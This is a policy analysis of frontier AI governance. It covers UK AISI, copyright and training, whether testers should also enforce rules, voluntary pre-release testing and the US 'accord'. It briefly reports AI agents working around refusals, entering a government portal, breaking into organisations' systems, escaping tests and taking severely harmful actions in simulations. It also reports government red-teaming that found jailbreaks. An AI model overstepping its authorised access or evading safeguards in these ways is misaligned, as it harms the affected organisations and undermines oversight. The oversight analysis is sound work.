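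Dropping the preferred option ended the confrontation but left the policy undecided. In December, News Anyway reported that the government had still not formally ruled out an exception for commercial AI, and that technology companies continued to lobby for one. Part of the debate is now about transparency, because creators cannot ask for payment if they don't know who copied their work. A petition to legally require disclosure of training data gathered more than 10,000 signatures. The government's August reply, published with Phelan in *Protect creators' rights*, offered to look at best practice. Baroness Keeley, who chairs a House of Lords committee on the subject, had already told ministers that best practice would not lead to licensing or allow proper enforcement.

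This delay hurts creators more than developers, who can carry on as before if they train abroad. Many of the people Collett consulted thought the lack of clear rules had stunted the market for licences. The existing deals vary widely. HarperCollins reportedly asks authors for permission and splits the fee equally with them, and Bloomsbury has reportedly offered a 20% royalty to those who opt in. Other publishers are said to earn millions without letting authors opt out.

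The breakup of DSIT made it less clear who would decide on copyright, because three departments now have a say instead of two. The government did not confirm Chris McDonald as intellectual property minister until late August.

In October Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Commons culture committee, wrote to the creative industries minister, Ian Murray, to ask who was responsible for AI and copyright. In the letter, which appears in the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026), she also asked about a consultation on digital copies of performers' voices and faces. The government had planned to launch the consultation in the summer.

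Burnham called creators, regulators and AI companies to a summit in Manchester in October. The organisers drafted "Manchester Principles", under which developers would need permission to use works, would credit the works they used and would find it cheaper to comply than to break the rules. A prime minister can bring together people whom three ministers might not. But the principles were a statement for the participants to refine, and companies could ignore them until ministers put something similar into law.

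#### India

India's proposal would end most of the bargaining over licences. In December 2025, a committee formed by the commerce ministry's industry promotion department published its *Working Paper on Generative AI and Copyright*, which recommended a compulsory licence. Developers could train without permission on any work they had lawfully accessed, but would have to pay royalties out of the revenue from their models. A government-appointed body would set the rate, and a single organisation would collect the money and share it among creators.

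This has an advantage over both an exception and ordinary licensing, because a small developer could not negotiate with millions of owners, nor an unknown poet with Google. But creators would lose the right to refuse, which many value more than a modest royalty. The collecting organisation would also have to decide how much each work had contributed to a model, which nobody can reliably measure.

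Nasscom, the technology industry's association, was on the committee but dissented, preferring a copyright exception with an opt-out. In India, the department that promotes industry also administers copyright, so the usual contest between an industry ministry and a culture ministry does not fit the country well. That department proposed the compromise months before the IT minister's coordinating group for AI existed.

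#### The United States

American copyright law has no specific exception for AI training. Developers rely on fair use, a general defence that judges assess by weighing factors such as the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original. In June 2025 two federal judges in California each ruled for a developer on training, but for different reasons. One found that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle that case. The other judge ruled for Meta because the authors suing it had offered too little evidence of market harm, and warned that training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances.

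Courts can make a company pay, which none of the ministries has managed to do. But they are slow, and a trial judge's decision does not bind other judges. The outcome also depends heavily on how well particular authors argued and where a particular company got its copies. This makes it hard for a publisher to know in advance what a licence is worth.

The executive branch has less influence over copyright than over security. The Copyright Office, part of the Library of Congress, advises Congress. In May 2025 it released a draft report concluding that some commercial AI training would go beyond fair use. Trump dismissed its director, Shira Perlmutter, the next day, and she sued to keep her post. Replacing the director could affect the office's future advice, but judges interpret copyright law for themselves, and only Congress can change it.

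## Should the body that tests models also enforce the rules?

No British regulator can stop a developer from releasing a model that UK AISI has found dangerous. ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* reports that Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights pointed this out in 2026. If Parliament creates such a power, it will have to choose whether to give it to the institute or to another body.

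### The case for one body

Few people can judge whether a model's high score on a biology test means real danger, and many of those who can work for AI companies. UK AISI has already hired some of these experts, and LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) proposes the institute as regulator for that reason. A separate regulator would have to compete for the same specialists or rely on reports that its own staff couldn't fully assess. Britain has at least 13 regulators with some responsibility for AI and none devoted to it, and MPs heard that these regulators' main difficulty was a lack of resources, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026).

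Regulators could instead use UK AISI's tools, model access and staff, as the Tony Blair Institute suggests in *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a position paper written with several academics. That would be cheaper than building a small copy of the institute in each of 13 regulators, though each regulator would still need someone who knew what to ask for.

Giving one body both tasks should also make it more likely that findings lead to action. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024) compares AI with medicines. A drug company has to meet the regulator's standards of evidence before it can sell a new drug, whereas AI developers decide whether their own models are fit to release. The think tank wanted UK AISI to have legal powers to demand models, training data and documents, and to block releases. Testers with those powers could act on a warning themselves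 instead of passing it through several offices, as Australian officials did with OpenAI's email.

*Safety first?* explains a weakness in the comparison with medicines. A cancer drug has a known use, so a regulator can weigh its benefits against its harms. Tests of a general-purpose model reveal much less about the safety of the thousands of products that other companies may build on it. A body that both tests models and enforces the rules also does not always act on what it knows. If it approved a model last year, it may be slow to announce that the approval was a mistake.

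The third argument is that companies cannot ignore a tester that can fine them. In its paper, the Tony Blair Institute doubts that fines change companies' behaviour much, and thinks Britain would struggle to block a release worldwide without help from other countries. Testers without enforcement powers also have some leverage. Araujo and colleagues suggest that developers cooperate partly because they expect stricter rules if they refuse. That leverage presumably weakens each year that a government promises a law but doesn't introduce it.

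### The case for two

The main argument for separating testing from enforcement is that developers tell more to people who cannot punish them. Germany's first arrangement raised the same worry. The Indian Express reported that companies now tell UK AISI how they have tried to fix the faults it finds. If each fault could become evidence of an offence, their lawyers would probably want to approve those conversations first.

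Supporters of combining testing and enforcement can reply that a tester with legal powers doesn't need companies to trust it, because it can demand the model and the documents. But a tester can demand only what it knows to ask for, and it is hard to compel an engineer to mention odd behaviour that nobody outside the company has noticed. The need for candour is therefore the most persuasive reason for keeping the two tasks apart.

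However, separating testing from enforcement won't keep developers candid if the tester passes everything it learns to the enforcer. The Tony Blair Institute's paper says UK AISI must not become a regulator because it would lose its trusted position, but also proposes that AISI report publicly on whether companies comply and that ministers be able to impose penalties based on its evidence. A developer would have almost as much reason to be guarded with AISI under this arrangement as with a regulator. The paper's contributors included staff of Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta, who had an obvious interest in a tester without enforcement powers, although contributors did not necessarily endorse every point.

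A law can encourage candour more directly by limiting how the authorities may use what a company discloses, as Australia's Rapid Review suggested. The country's parliamentary committee on AI recommended this "limited use" protection for frontier developers that report unauthorised activity, but Piper Alderman points out that the government did not mention it when announcing new duties in November. The protection could work whether one body both tests and enforces or two bodies divide those jobs. Its drafters would need to prevent a company from escaping all penalties by confessing quickly.

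Recruitment is a weaker argument for separating testing from enforcement. Araujo and colleagues think the first institutes benefited from being small, expert and free of complicated procedures, and that regulatory powers would have brought bureaucracy and political trouble. A scientist who joined UK AISI to study models might well leave if the job became preparing case files. But Mint's *AI oversight* reports that many of the institute's staff want government to intervene more, and some of them might be glad to work for a body that could act on their findings. A regulator can also employ lawyers to handle the cases.

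Giving testers enforcement powers could also limit what they publish. UK AISI could update its April findings on Mythos within about a month because no penalty depended on them. If one had, the company would have challenged the method in court and the testers would have had to defend it as witnesses. They might then have published less, or only what was beyond dispute. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Must Not Undermine NIST’s Integrity* (2024), from the American security think tank CNAS, raises a related concern that regulatory work would draw NIST, the US standards agency, into political decisions and cast doubt on its neutrality.

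Yet institutes without enforcement powers have not always kept their science public. UK AISI's staff are bound by strict non-disclosure agreements, according to Mint. CAISI cannot fine anyone, but it stopped publishing its assessments when White House officials told it to.

### Promoting an industry while policing it

Enforcement can serve the same aim as testing, but it often conflicts with promotion, because a strict decision may drive away the investment that the same body is supposed to attract. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, already does some promotion and some enforcement. In August 2026 it was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents broke into other organisations' systems. A month earlier it had proposed temporary relief from parts of data protection law for innovators testing ideas, according to ITPro's *Reports: UK could consider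 regulation*. These two activities are compatible, but the staff who grant relief need to be free to refuse a company that ministers are trying to attract.

UK AISI may take on a promotional role of its own. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want it to help British firms that test and certify AI become trusted providers, in an industry the government thinks could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. They acknowledge that this would require a wider mandate. The role would also give the institute a reason to praise firms whose work it might later have to criticise.

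Even a tester with no duty to promote the AI industry can grow too close to it. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) warns that institutes need good relations with developers to get access, and that those relations create a risk of capture and reduce the appetite for tougher enforcement. This is a reason to doubt that UK AISI would make a strict regulator, at least at first, and to have someone check its findings if it remains only a tester.

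### The Atomic Energy Commission

The United States faced the conflict between promoting and policing an industry when it opened nuclear power to private companies. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which allowed them in, made the Atomic Energy Commission responsible for both encouraging them and keeping their reactors safe. By the early 1970s, critics thought the commission favored the industry too much to regulate it properly. At hearings that began in 1972, engineers from government laboratories questioned whether emergency cooling systems would work as the commission assumed, and opponents accused it of playing down such doubts.

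President Gerald Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974. It abolished the Atomic Energy Commission, assigned safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and moved research and development to a separate energy agency. The new regulator opened in January 1975. Safety was one motive, but after the oil embargo of 1973 the government also hoped that a specialised regulator would license power stations faster.

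Congress separated the promotion of nuclear power from its regulation, but it gave the new regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, its own research office to check the industry's safety claims. In that respect the commission is more like the EU's AI Office than UK AISI. People sometimes cite this case as a reason to keep testing separate from enforcement, but it doesn't support that conclusion.

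The analogy with the Atomic Energy Commission holds for a ministry that both courts AI companies and polices them, as the US Commerce Department has come close to doing with Anthropic. It fails in other ways. The Commission had built reactors and weapons itself, whereas private companies develop frontier models. A reactor also stays in one place, where the regulator can inspect it for decades, but anyone who obtains a copy of a model can run it elsewhere.

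The nuclear comparison fits better if the state itself develops the AI. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) considers a government-led project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. It proposes a safety board whose approval the project would need before training much larger models or using them for certain research. The closest model for the board is the nuclear regulator's five-member commission. The board would judge technical safety and leave strategy to others, partly so that it doesn't hold too much power.

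The United States separated the regulation of nuclear power from its promotion in 1975. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a presidential commission found that some of the old promotional attitude had survived in the new regulator, which had inherited much of its staff from its predecessor.

### Air accident investigation

Another American reform of the same period separated fact-finding from enforcement. The National Transportation Safety Board had investigated air accidents since 1967, but it belonged to the same department, the Department of Transportation, as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA approves aircraft designs and enforces safety rules, so an honest investigation might have to conclude that it had approved a bad design.

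Congress passed the Independent Safety Board Act at the end of 1974, and the National Transportation Safety Board left the Department of Transportation on 1 April 1975. Congress reasoned that nobody could properly criticise a department's safety work while belonging to that department.

An investigator without enforcement powers can find a dangerous fault and still not get it fixed, as happened with the DC-10 airliner. In June 1972 a DC-10's cargo door blew out over Ontario, and the pilots managed to land. Within weeks, the US National Transportation Safety Board recommended changes to the door. The Federal Aviation Administration could have ordered the repair but left it to an informal understanding with the manufacturer. In March 1974 another DC-10 lost its cargo door near Paris, and all 346 people on board died. A body that tests AI models but cannot enforce rules could likewise report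 a fault to the right agency and be unable to make it act.

The 1974 act required the transportation secretary to answer each of the board's recommendations in writing within 90 days, so that a refusal would at least be on record, but it did not give the board power to ground aircraft. The board can also demand records and compel witnesses to testify, and the law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages. A body can therefore have a legal right to evidence without any power to punish, though much of the British debate treats granting the two powers as a single decision.

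The analogy holds best for incidents. An independent investigator could have established why OpenAI's agent worked around several refusals in Australia, and could have criticised both the company and the agencies. Everyone notices when an airliner crashes, but OpenAI took weeks to record what its agent had done, so an AI investigator would need a law on incident reporting to learn of such cases.

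Aviation's separation of accident investigation from regulation is a poor guide to testing before release, because the regulator, the FAA, is responsible for that testing and relies heavily on manufacturers' own staff to do it. Countries that want to copy aviation would therefore let the regulator oversee tests before release and set up a separate body to investigate failures afterwards.

### Three arrangements compared

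Governments are now trying three arrangements for AI, though Australia's exists only as a plan.

| Question | EU: tester and regulator in one body | Australia: tester beside a separate regulator | Britain: tester with no regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can testers insist on access? | Yes | Yes, if the law follows the plan | No |
| Who can act on a dangerous finding? | The AI Office itself | The new regulator | Ministers, mostly by persuasion |
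| What does a developer risk by being open? | A penalty from the office it confides in | Depends on what the institute may pass on | Mainly bad publicity |
| Where are the experts? | In the regulator | In the institute; the regulator will need some | In the institute |
| Does the host also promote AI? | Yes, the European Commission does | Yes for the institute; no host named for the regulator | Yes, the centre of government does |

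Britain's institute, which has no enforcement powers, has had the best access so far, but it has also had far more money than most, so its access may not be due to its lack of powers. In 2024 Araujo and colleagues thought the EU's AI Office was unlikely to work at the forefront of evaluation. They cited funding, talent and access to the leading companies as reasons, but not its power to punish. No country has yet tried to find out whether a well-funded tester with enforcement powers can win developers' confidence. If such a tester failed, the case for separating the two roles would be stronger.

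### Putting UK AISI into law

Ministers renamed UK AISI in 2025 and moved it in 2026 without needing an act of Parliament. A statute could protect the institute's existence and its right to publish, but would not automatically give it power over companies. The proposals since 2024 differ mainly on whether it should have that power.

Peter Kyle set out Labour's first version in February 2024, when the party was in opposition. It would have required companies to share test data with the government and tell it when they planned to build systems above a certain level of capability, according to Bird & Bird's *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech*. Kyle was more cautious in government. In November 2024 he planned to make the voluntary testing agreements binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run from day to day, according to Tech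 Monitor. The same month, a minister promised the House of Lords that the institute would have a statutory footing, according to Parallel Parliament's *Large Language Models and Generative AI* (2024). By December Kyle was assuring MPs that the legal conditions would be no stricter than the voluntary ones, according to *UK’s AI safety code won’t be stricter when made law* (Hersey, 2024).

This version would have made the institute more independent and its access more secure, but left enforcement vague. The Tony Blair Institute's paper added some detail, using the National Data Guardian as a model. The Guardian is an adviser on health data who is independent by law and issues guidance, while the Information Commissioner's Office holds the enforcement powers. The paper also warned that the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation had been less effective because the government never made it independent,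 as it had intended to.

The same thing then happened to the plans for UK AISI. In July 2025 the technology minister Feryal Clark was asked whether the institute would get statutory powers, and she replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use. Baroness Lloyd gave much the same answer that October when asked about binding regulatory functions. Oversight at the point of use would not help with a model that its developer is still using for internal training and evaluation, as OpenAI was with the model that entered Australia's Medicare portal. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) found that, by early 2026, Parliament had still not passed a law requiring evaluation.

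LabourList's article proposes the widest role for the institute. Parliament would ban the pursuit of superintelligence, or AI smarter than people, and UK AISI could monitor companies' development work and enforce the ban. In September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a private member's bill with a similar ban, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI. The bill would also restrict the "precursors" that someone might use to build such a system, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). Private members' bills seldom become law without government support.

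Other proposals in 2026 favoured a new regulator. In July, the Ada Lovelace Institute called for a dedicated regulator that could compel access, set conditions for release and intervene when a model caused harm, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). Two years earlier, the institute had wanted UK AISI itself to have powers. The human rights committee, which Sobel chairs, wanted a single statutory body that could oversee the entire AI supply chain and impose sanctions.

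The Commons business committee proposed the most precise division of labour, summarised in the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. Ministers would decide how much risk the country should accept, because they answer to Parliament. UK AISI would supply the evidence. A separate regulator could demand independent checks of developers' safety claims, pause dangerous training, prohibit a release and suspend a service already in use. The testers would not have to decide what the public should tolerate, but the regulator would need enough experts to act on their evidence quickly. The regulator would also be expensive. The Ada Lovelace Institute estimated in 2024 that established safety regulators typically cost more than £100 million a year, well above UK AISI's basic allocation, and suggested that the industry might have to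 pay through fees or levies.

The government has not adopted any of these plans. Kanishka Narayan said in August 2026 that he would consider a law to require testing if one became necessary. According to 10 Downing Street, Andy Burnham called on 30 November for independent experts to be able to check how developers manage risks. He also offered companies an evaluation by UK AISI, which they can still decline.

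## How does voluntary testing work, and how reliable is it?

Developers can decline an evaluation by UK AISI, but most leading companies have signed access agreements, which set out what they intend to share and what the testers will do in return.

### What the agreements promise

In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding with the American institute that later became CAISI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive major new models before and after their public release, and the two sides would research how to measure and reduce risks. Jackson (2024) points out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that such memoranda are not legally binding. The government therefore could not have sued either company for withholding its next model.

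Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with CAISI in May 2026. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had also renegotiated the two older agreements to match the commerce secretary's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan. The terms of voluntary testing can therefore change when a government's priorities do, even if the companies are content with the existing terms.

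In Britain, developers often promise to cooperate as part of a wider deal. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) describes the British government's memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and the Canadian developer Cohere, all of which include commitments to work with UK AISI. Google DeepMind has a research partnership with the institute that covers shared data and joint publications. In August 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Reuters that Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*.

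Testers' access has improved since the first agreements. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how occasional consultations grew into access at several stages of a model's development. Early access is more useful than access in the week of a launch, because the company can still change the model without breaking a public promise.

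Developers mostly decide how long testers get. NIST's announcements mention no minimum, and the 30 days in the June 2026 executive order are a maximum. Private evaluators depend on companies in the same way. METR, an American non-profit that measures what AI models can do, had only "a limited window" in March 2026 to examine an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, according to a passage quoted in thezvi's *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*.

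NIST's announcements also mention no right to publish results, and CAISI stopped publishing its model assessments in 2026 when White House officials told it to. UK AISI publishes some findings, but the British government does not routinely confirm which models the institute has tested. In January 2026 an MP noted that Google DeepMind had provided Gemini 3 before release and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. Narayan replied that the government did not give "a running commentary", according to Parallel Parliament.

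NIST describes the 2026 agreements as supporting "voluntary product improvements", so a developer that learns of a serious fault decides for itself whether to repair it, postpone the launch or go ahead anyway.

### What testing has achieved

The best-documented fix involved ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks for users. CAISI found two new security flaws in it and built a trial attack that got past its protections about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, according to *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), a summary of the company's own account. UK AISI had meanwhile been attacking the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 since May 2025, in weekly rounds and with tools that OpenAI does not give the public.

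Beaumont, then the institute's director, reports that its biological testing with OpenAI and Anthropic revealed dozens of vulnerabilities. Some were new routes to a "universal jailbreak", a method that gets a model to answer many forbidden questions instead of one. Beaumont does not say how many of the vulnerabilities the companies fixed.

Almost all of this evidence comes from the companies and the testers, who both benefit when their cooperation looks successful. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments*, for example, relies on what OpenAI and Anthropic said about the faults. These accounts are still fairly good evidence that testing finds real problems, since a company has little reason to invent flaws in its own product. They are weaker evidence that companies fix most of those problems, because companies can choose which fixes to announce.

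The list of models that governments have tested is incomplete for the same reason. UK AISI had early access to Gemini 3, the first Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, among others. CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations, but NIST does not name the models, and the total doesn't show how many others were released without a government test.

One known gap in the American review is that it leaves out open models. The White House decided in August 2026 to review only "closed" models, which developers keep under tight control, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026). Testing before release would be especially useful for a powerful open model, because anyone can download it and the developer cannot recall the copies if a tester later finds something dangerous.

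Governments without a well-established institute often get models late. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, received GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release on 3 September 2026, but it waited five months for a version of Mythos, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. Thirty members of the European Parliament demanded access in May, and Anthropic agreed in principle in June. A parliamentary committee also invited the company to a hearing, but it declined, citing short notice. A tester that receives a model after launch can still warn users and find faults to fix in the next version, but it can no longer influence the release.

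### The interruption of British access

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners in Project Glasswing, an industry group it had formed around the first Mythos, without giving UK AISI the model beforehand. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the Financial Times reported that no developer had previously withheld a major model from the institute before launch, and that comparable American organisations did have access. British officials feared that American AI companies were becoming protectionist.

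Anthropic did not explain the decision publicly. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* points out that Mythos 5 had also gone only to selected American organisations, yet UK AISI had been able to test it. Anthropic had paused some external cyber evaluations after the institute's agents attacked real targets in July, which may have played a part. But when it announced Mythos 5.1, the company said it was coordinating with the US government to widen access, which suggests another reason.

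The British government pointed out that UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before release that same week. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the missing model in a letter to a parliamentary committee. He wrote that the institute's "trusted relationships" still let it test models that marked jumps in the whole industry's abilities, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

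On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until American agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior official told Politico that the government wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models, and that this was the policy for every new frontier model "because they're American companies".

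The timing was embarrassing for Andy Burnham, who had spent that week at the United Nations promoting UK AISI as a leader in AI safety. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg on 25 September, while others played down its importance, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The government said the institute still worked closely with the United States and both companies.

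The American explanation makes some sense, because a model that is good at finding flaws will find them in American government systems too, and a head start gives agencies time to repair them. The explanation is less convincing as a reason to exclude a few testers in an allied government when dozens of private organisations already have the model. The Next Web doesn't report how many partners had Mythos 5.1, but Anthropic had given the first Mythos to about 40.

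The White House then reversed its position, and on 11 October the Telegraph reported that developers could again share models with UK AISI before release, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* attributes the reversal to lobbying by Narayan, who confirmed the next day that testing had resumed.

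Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the interruption lasted 17 days, which matches the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. It may have lasted longer. If the American policy is also why Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, the interruption lasted at least 40 days, counting from that model's release.

That was long enough for UK AISI to miss a useful test. eWeek reports that in Anthropic's own simulations, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic cautioned that the simulations do not predict behaviour in real use. UK AISI had recently seen agents misbehave in tests, so it was well placed to check whether the new model was safer, but it could not do so before the launch.

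#### Two permissions instead of one

When UK AISI tested the first Mythos, it seemed to need only Anthropic's consent. In September it turned out to need the US government's consent as well. The White House made a request and, as far as the reports show, gave no legal order, but Anthropic had good reason to comply after its experience in June.

The June export ban on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 covered even foreign employees of American companies and cyber defenders in allied countries (Chatham House, *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026). The day after the ban began, Anthropic suspended both models for all users. After this experience, a company will probably be reluctant to refuse the next request.

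Kim Myuhng-joo, who heads South Korea's safety institute, told MLex that US restrictions on Mythos had unsettled institutes in other countries (Yoo, 2026, *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says*). At a meeting in Seoul in July, delegates from safety institutes asked to receive relevant American government information earlier, before Washington took similar steps. Kim was also concerned that tighter American and Chinese controls could leave countries outside the leading group at a strategic disadvantage.

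Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns for creators' rights, responded to the loss of Mythos 5.1 by arguing that an institute dependent on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should require independent testing, The Next Web reported. A legal requirement would have helped less than this suggests, because Parliament can set conditions for selling a model in Britain, but Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations.

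Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute thought that any British strategy that relied on UK AISI beyond the next two years was "unserious". That looks too pessimistic now that access has returned, but it returned because one minister persuaded a foreign government, and another might fail to. The United States also loses when Britain cannot test, because an American review can't simply replace a British one. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, noted that UK AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI.

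Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to develop work that depends less on access, in case it loses access again. They suggest research on verification technology and on how to identify AI agents and trace their actions. This research would keep the institute useful, but ministers would not learn from it what an unreleased model can do.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, while British access was still interrupted, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should have:

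1. Controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and that keep it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and makes sure someone acts on them.

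The design resembles the way large companies check their finances. It could catch a common failure, in which engineers know about a problem but nobody senior hears of it. It also covers a model during training, unlike a test just before launch. But the reports go to the company's own board. None of the four layers, as Infosecurity Magazine describes them, requires a company to send its results to CAISI or to let government testers in.

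The external audit is the most valuable part of the accord but also the least defined. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes that the accord does not specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply. If a company can choose its auditor and agree the questions in advance, a favourable report may mean very little. The accord may also change little for several signatories, including Anthropic and OpenAI, which had already committed to independent evaluators, according to Eastland's *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*.

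It was a larger change for the administration. Trump's former AI czar David Sacks, who attended the White House lunch, had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience". Many officials had distrusted evaluators because of their ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters often favour slowing AI development.

No court or agency can enforce the accord, which creates no fine, offence or power to block a model. Trump called it "morally binding", meaning in practice that a company that breaks it may face criticism from politicians, investors and the public, according to Outlook India's *Trump Says AI Deal Is ‘Morally Binding’, Urges Tech Giants To ‘Self-Police’*.

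Trump also expected the companies to be "policing each other", according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026). Rivals have the expertise to recognise poor safety work, but they rarely see inside one another's laboratories. A company whose own agents have escaped from tests may also be reluctant to complain when a rival's agents do the same.

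The accord was to have some outside supervision. Trump suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise" and promised to name someone to oversee the accord (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Five days later he announced the Super Intelligence Force. On 9 October, The Straits Times reports, the force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. This wording is firmer than anything in the accord and suggests that the administration already found self-policing insufficient.

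The accord and CAISI's agreements cover slightly different companies. Microsoft has an agreement with CAISI but did not sign the accord. Meta signed the accord but is not among the five companies whose agreements NIST announced in 2024 and 2026. Finding out what a particular developer has promised therefore requires checking several documents, none of which is binding.

### Why companies comply anyway

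Governments buy a lot of software, and they can refuse to buy untested AI models. In May 2026 the Trump administration was considering a plan that would require the Pentagon to safety-test models used by federal, state and local governments, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). A developer that refused such a test would lose all those customers.

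This threat is weaker when the government badly needs the product, as the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic shows. Two months after the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk, the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies get around the designation and use Anthropic's new models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). The dispute was about how the military could use the models, not about testing, so a company might reasonably worry that officials would use a purchasing rule written for safety to win a different argument.

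A developer's reputation matters more than it did a few years ago. In a Quinnipiac University poll that Eastland cites, more than seven in ten American voters said they preferred candidates who supported stricter limits on AI. After a summer in which several companies' agents broke into other organisations' systems, a developer benefits if it can say that a government institute has examined its model.

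But public opinion puts pressure on developers only when people know that a test was skipped. Mythos 5.1 attracted attention because journalists found out that UK AISI had not tested it and the institute's director confirmed this. When ministers decline to say which models the institute has tested, they protect its relations with developers but also make it easier for a developer to skip a test unnoticed. Publishing a list of models and test dates would make this pressure much stronger without revealing dangerous details.

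Companies also cooperate in the hope of avoiding stricter laws, or at least influencing them. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024) says the first American agreements came amid a growing push for regulation, including a controversial bill in California. The timing doesn't prove that the bill caused the agreements, since both companies had other reasons to want government expertise. In Britain, Narayan had raised the possibility of a law. A few weeks later, Chi Onwurah of the Commons science committee wrote to ask him whether voluntary commitments were still enough now that OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

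Fear of legislation can also lead to promises meant to replace it. Eastland describes the September accord as an attempt to sidestep new government rules, weeks before an election in which AI had become an issue. The accord does say that it may make sense to turn the four layers into law "over time", but it sets no date.

In the United States, companies worry more immediately about what the executive can already do to them. In June 2026, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* reports that OpenAI's executives said at the time that the promised voluntary framework did not yet exist. The company still agreed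 to the request, two weeks after the export ban on Anthropic.

Anthropic and OpenAI now need the government's approval for their lists of early partners, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. The White House calls participation voluntary, but people familiar with the arrangement told CNBC otherwise.

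## Where does the law already require testing before release?

Neither British law nor US federal law requires developers to let a government institute test an unreleased model. China, the European Union, South Korea and California have binding rules for developers of advanced AI, and New York's take effect on 1 January 2027. These rules differ on which models they cover, who does the testing, what developers must show, whether they must show it before release, and who can stop a model that fails.

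### China

China comes closest to making developers get permission. Article 17 of its 2023 interim measures on generative AI requires certain services to undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms with the government. A draft would have applied the assessment to every generative AI service for the public (Library of Congress, 2023), but the final version covers only services "with public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities". The phrase is vague, but a general chatbot with millions of users plainly fits it. According to China Law Translate's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, the measures apply to services for the public in mainland China, so a model that a developer uses only for its own research seems to fall outside them.

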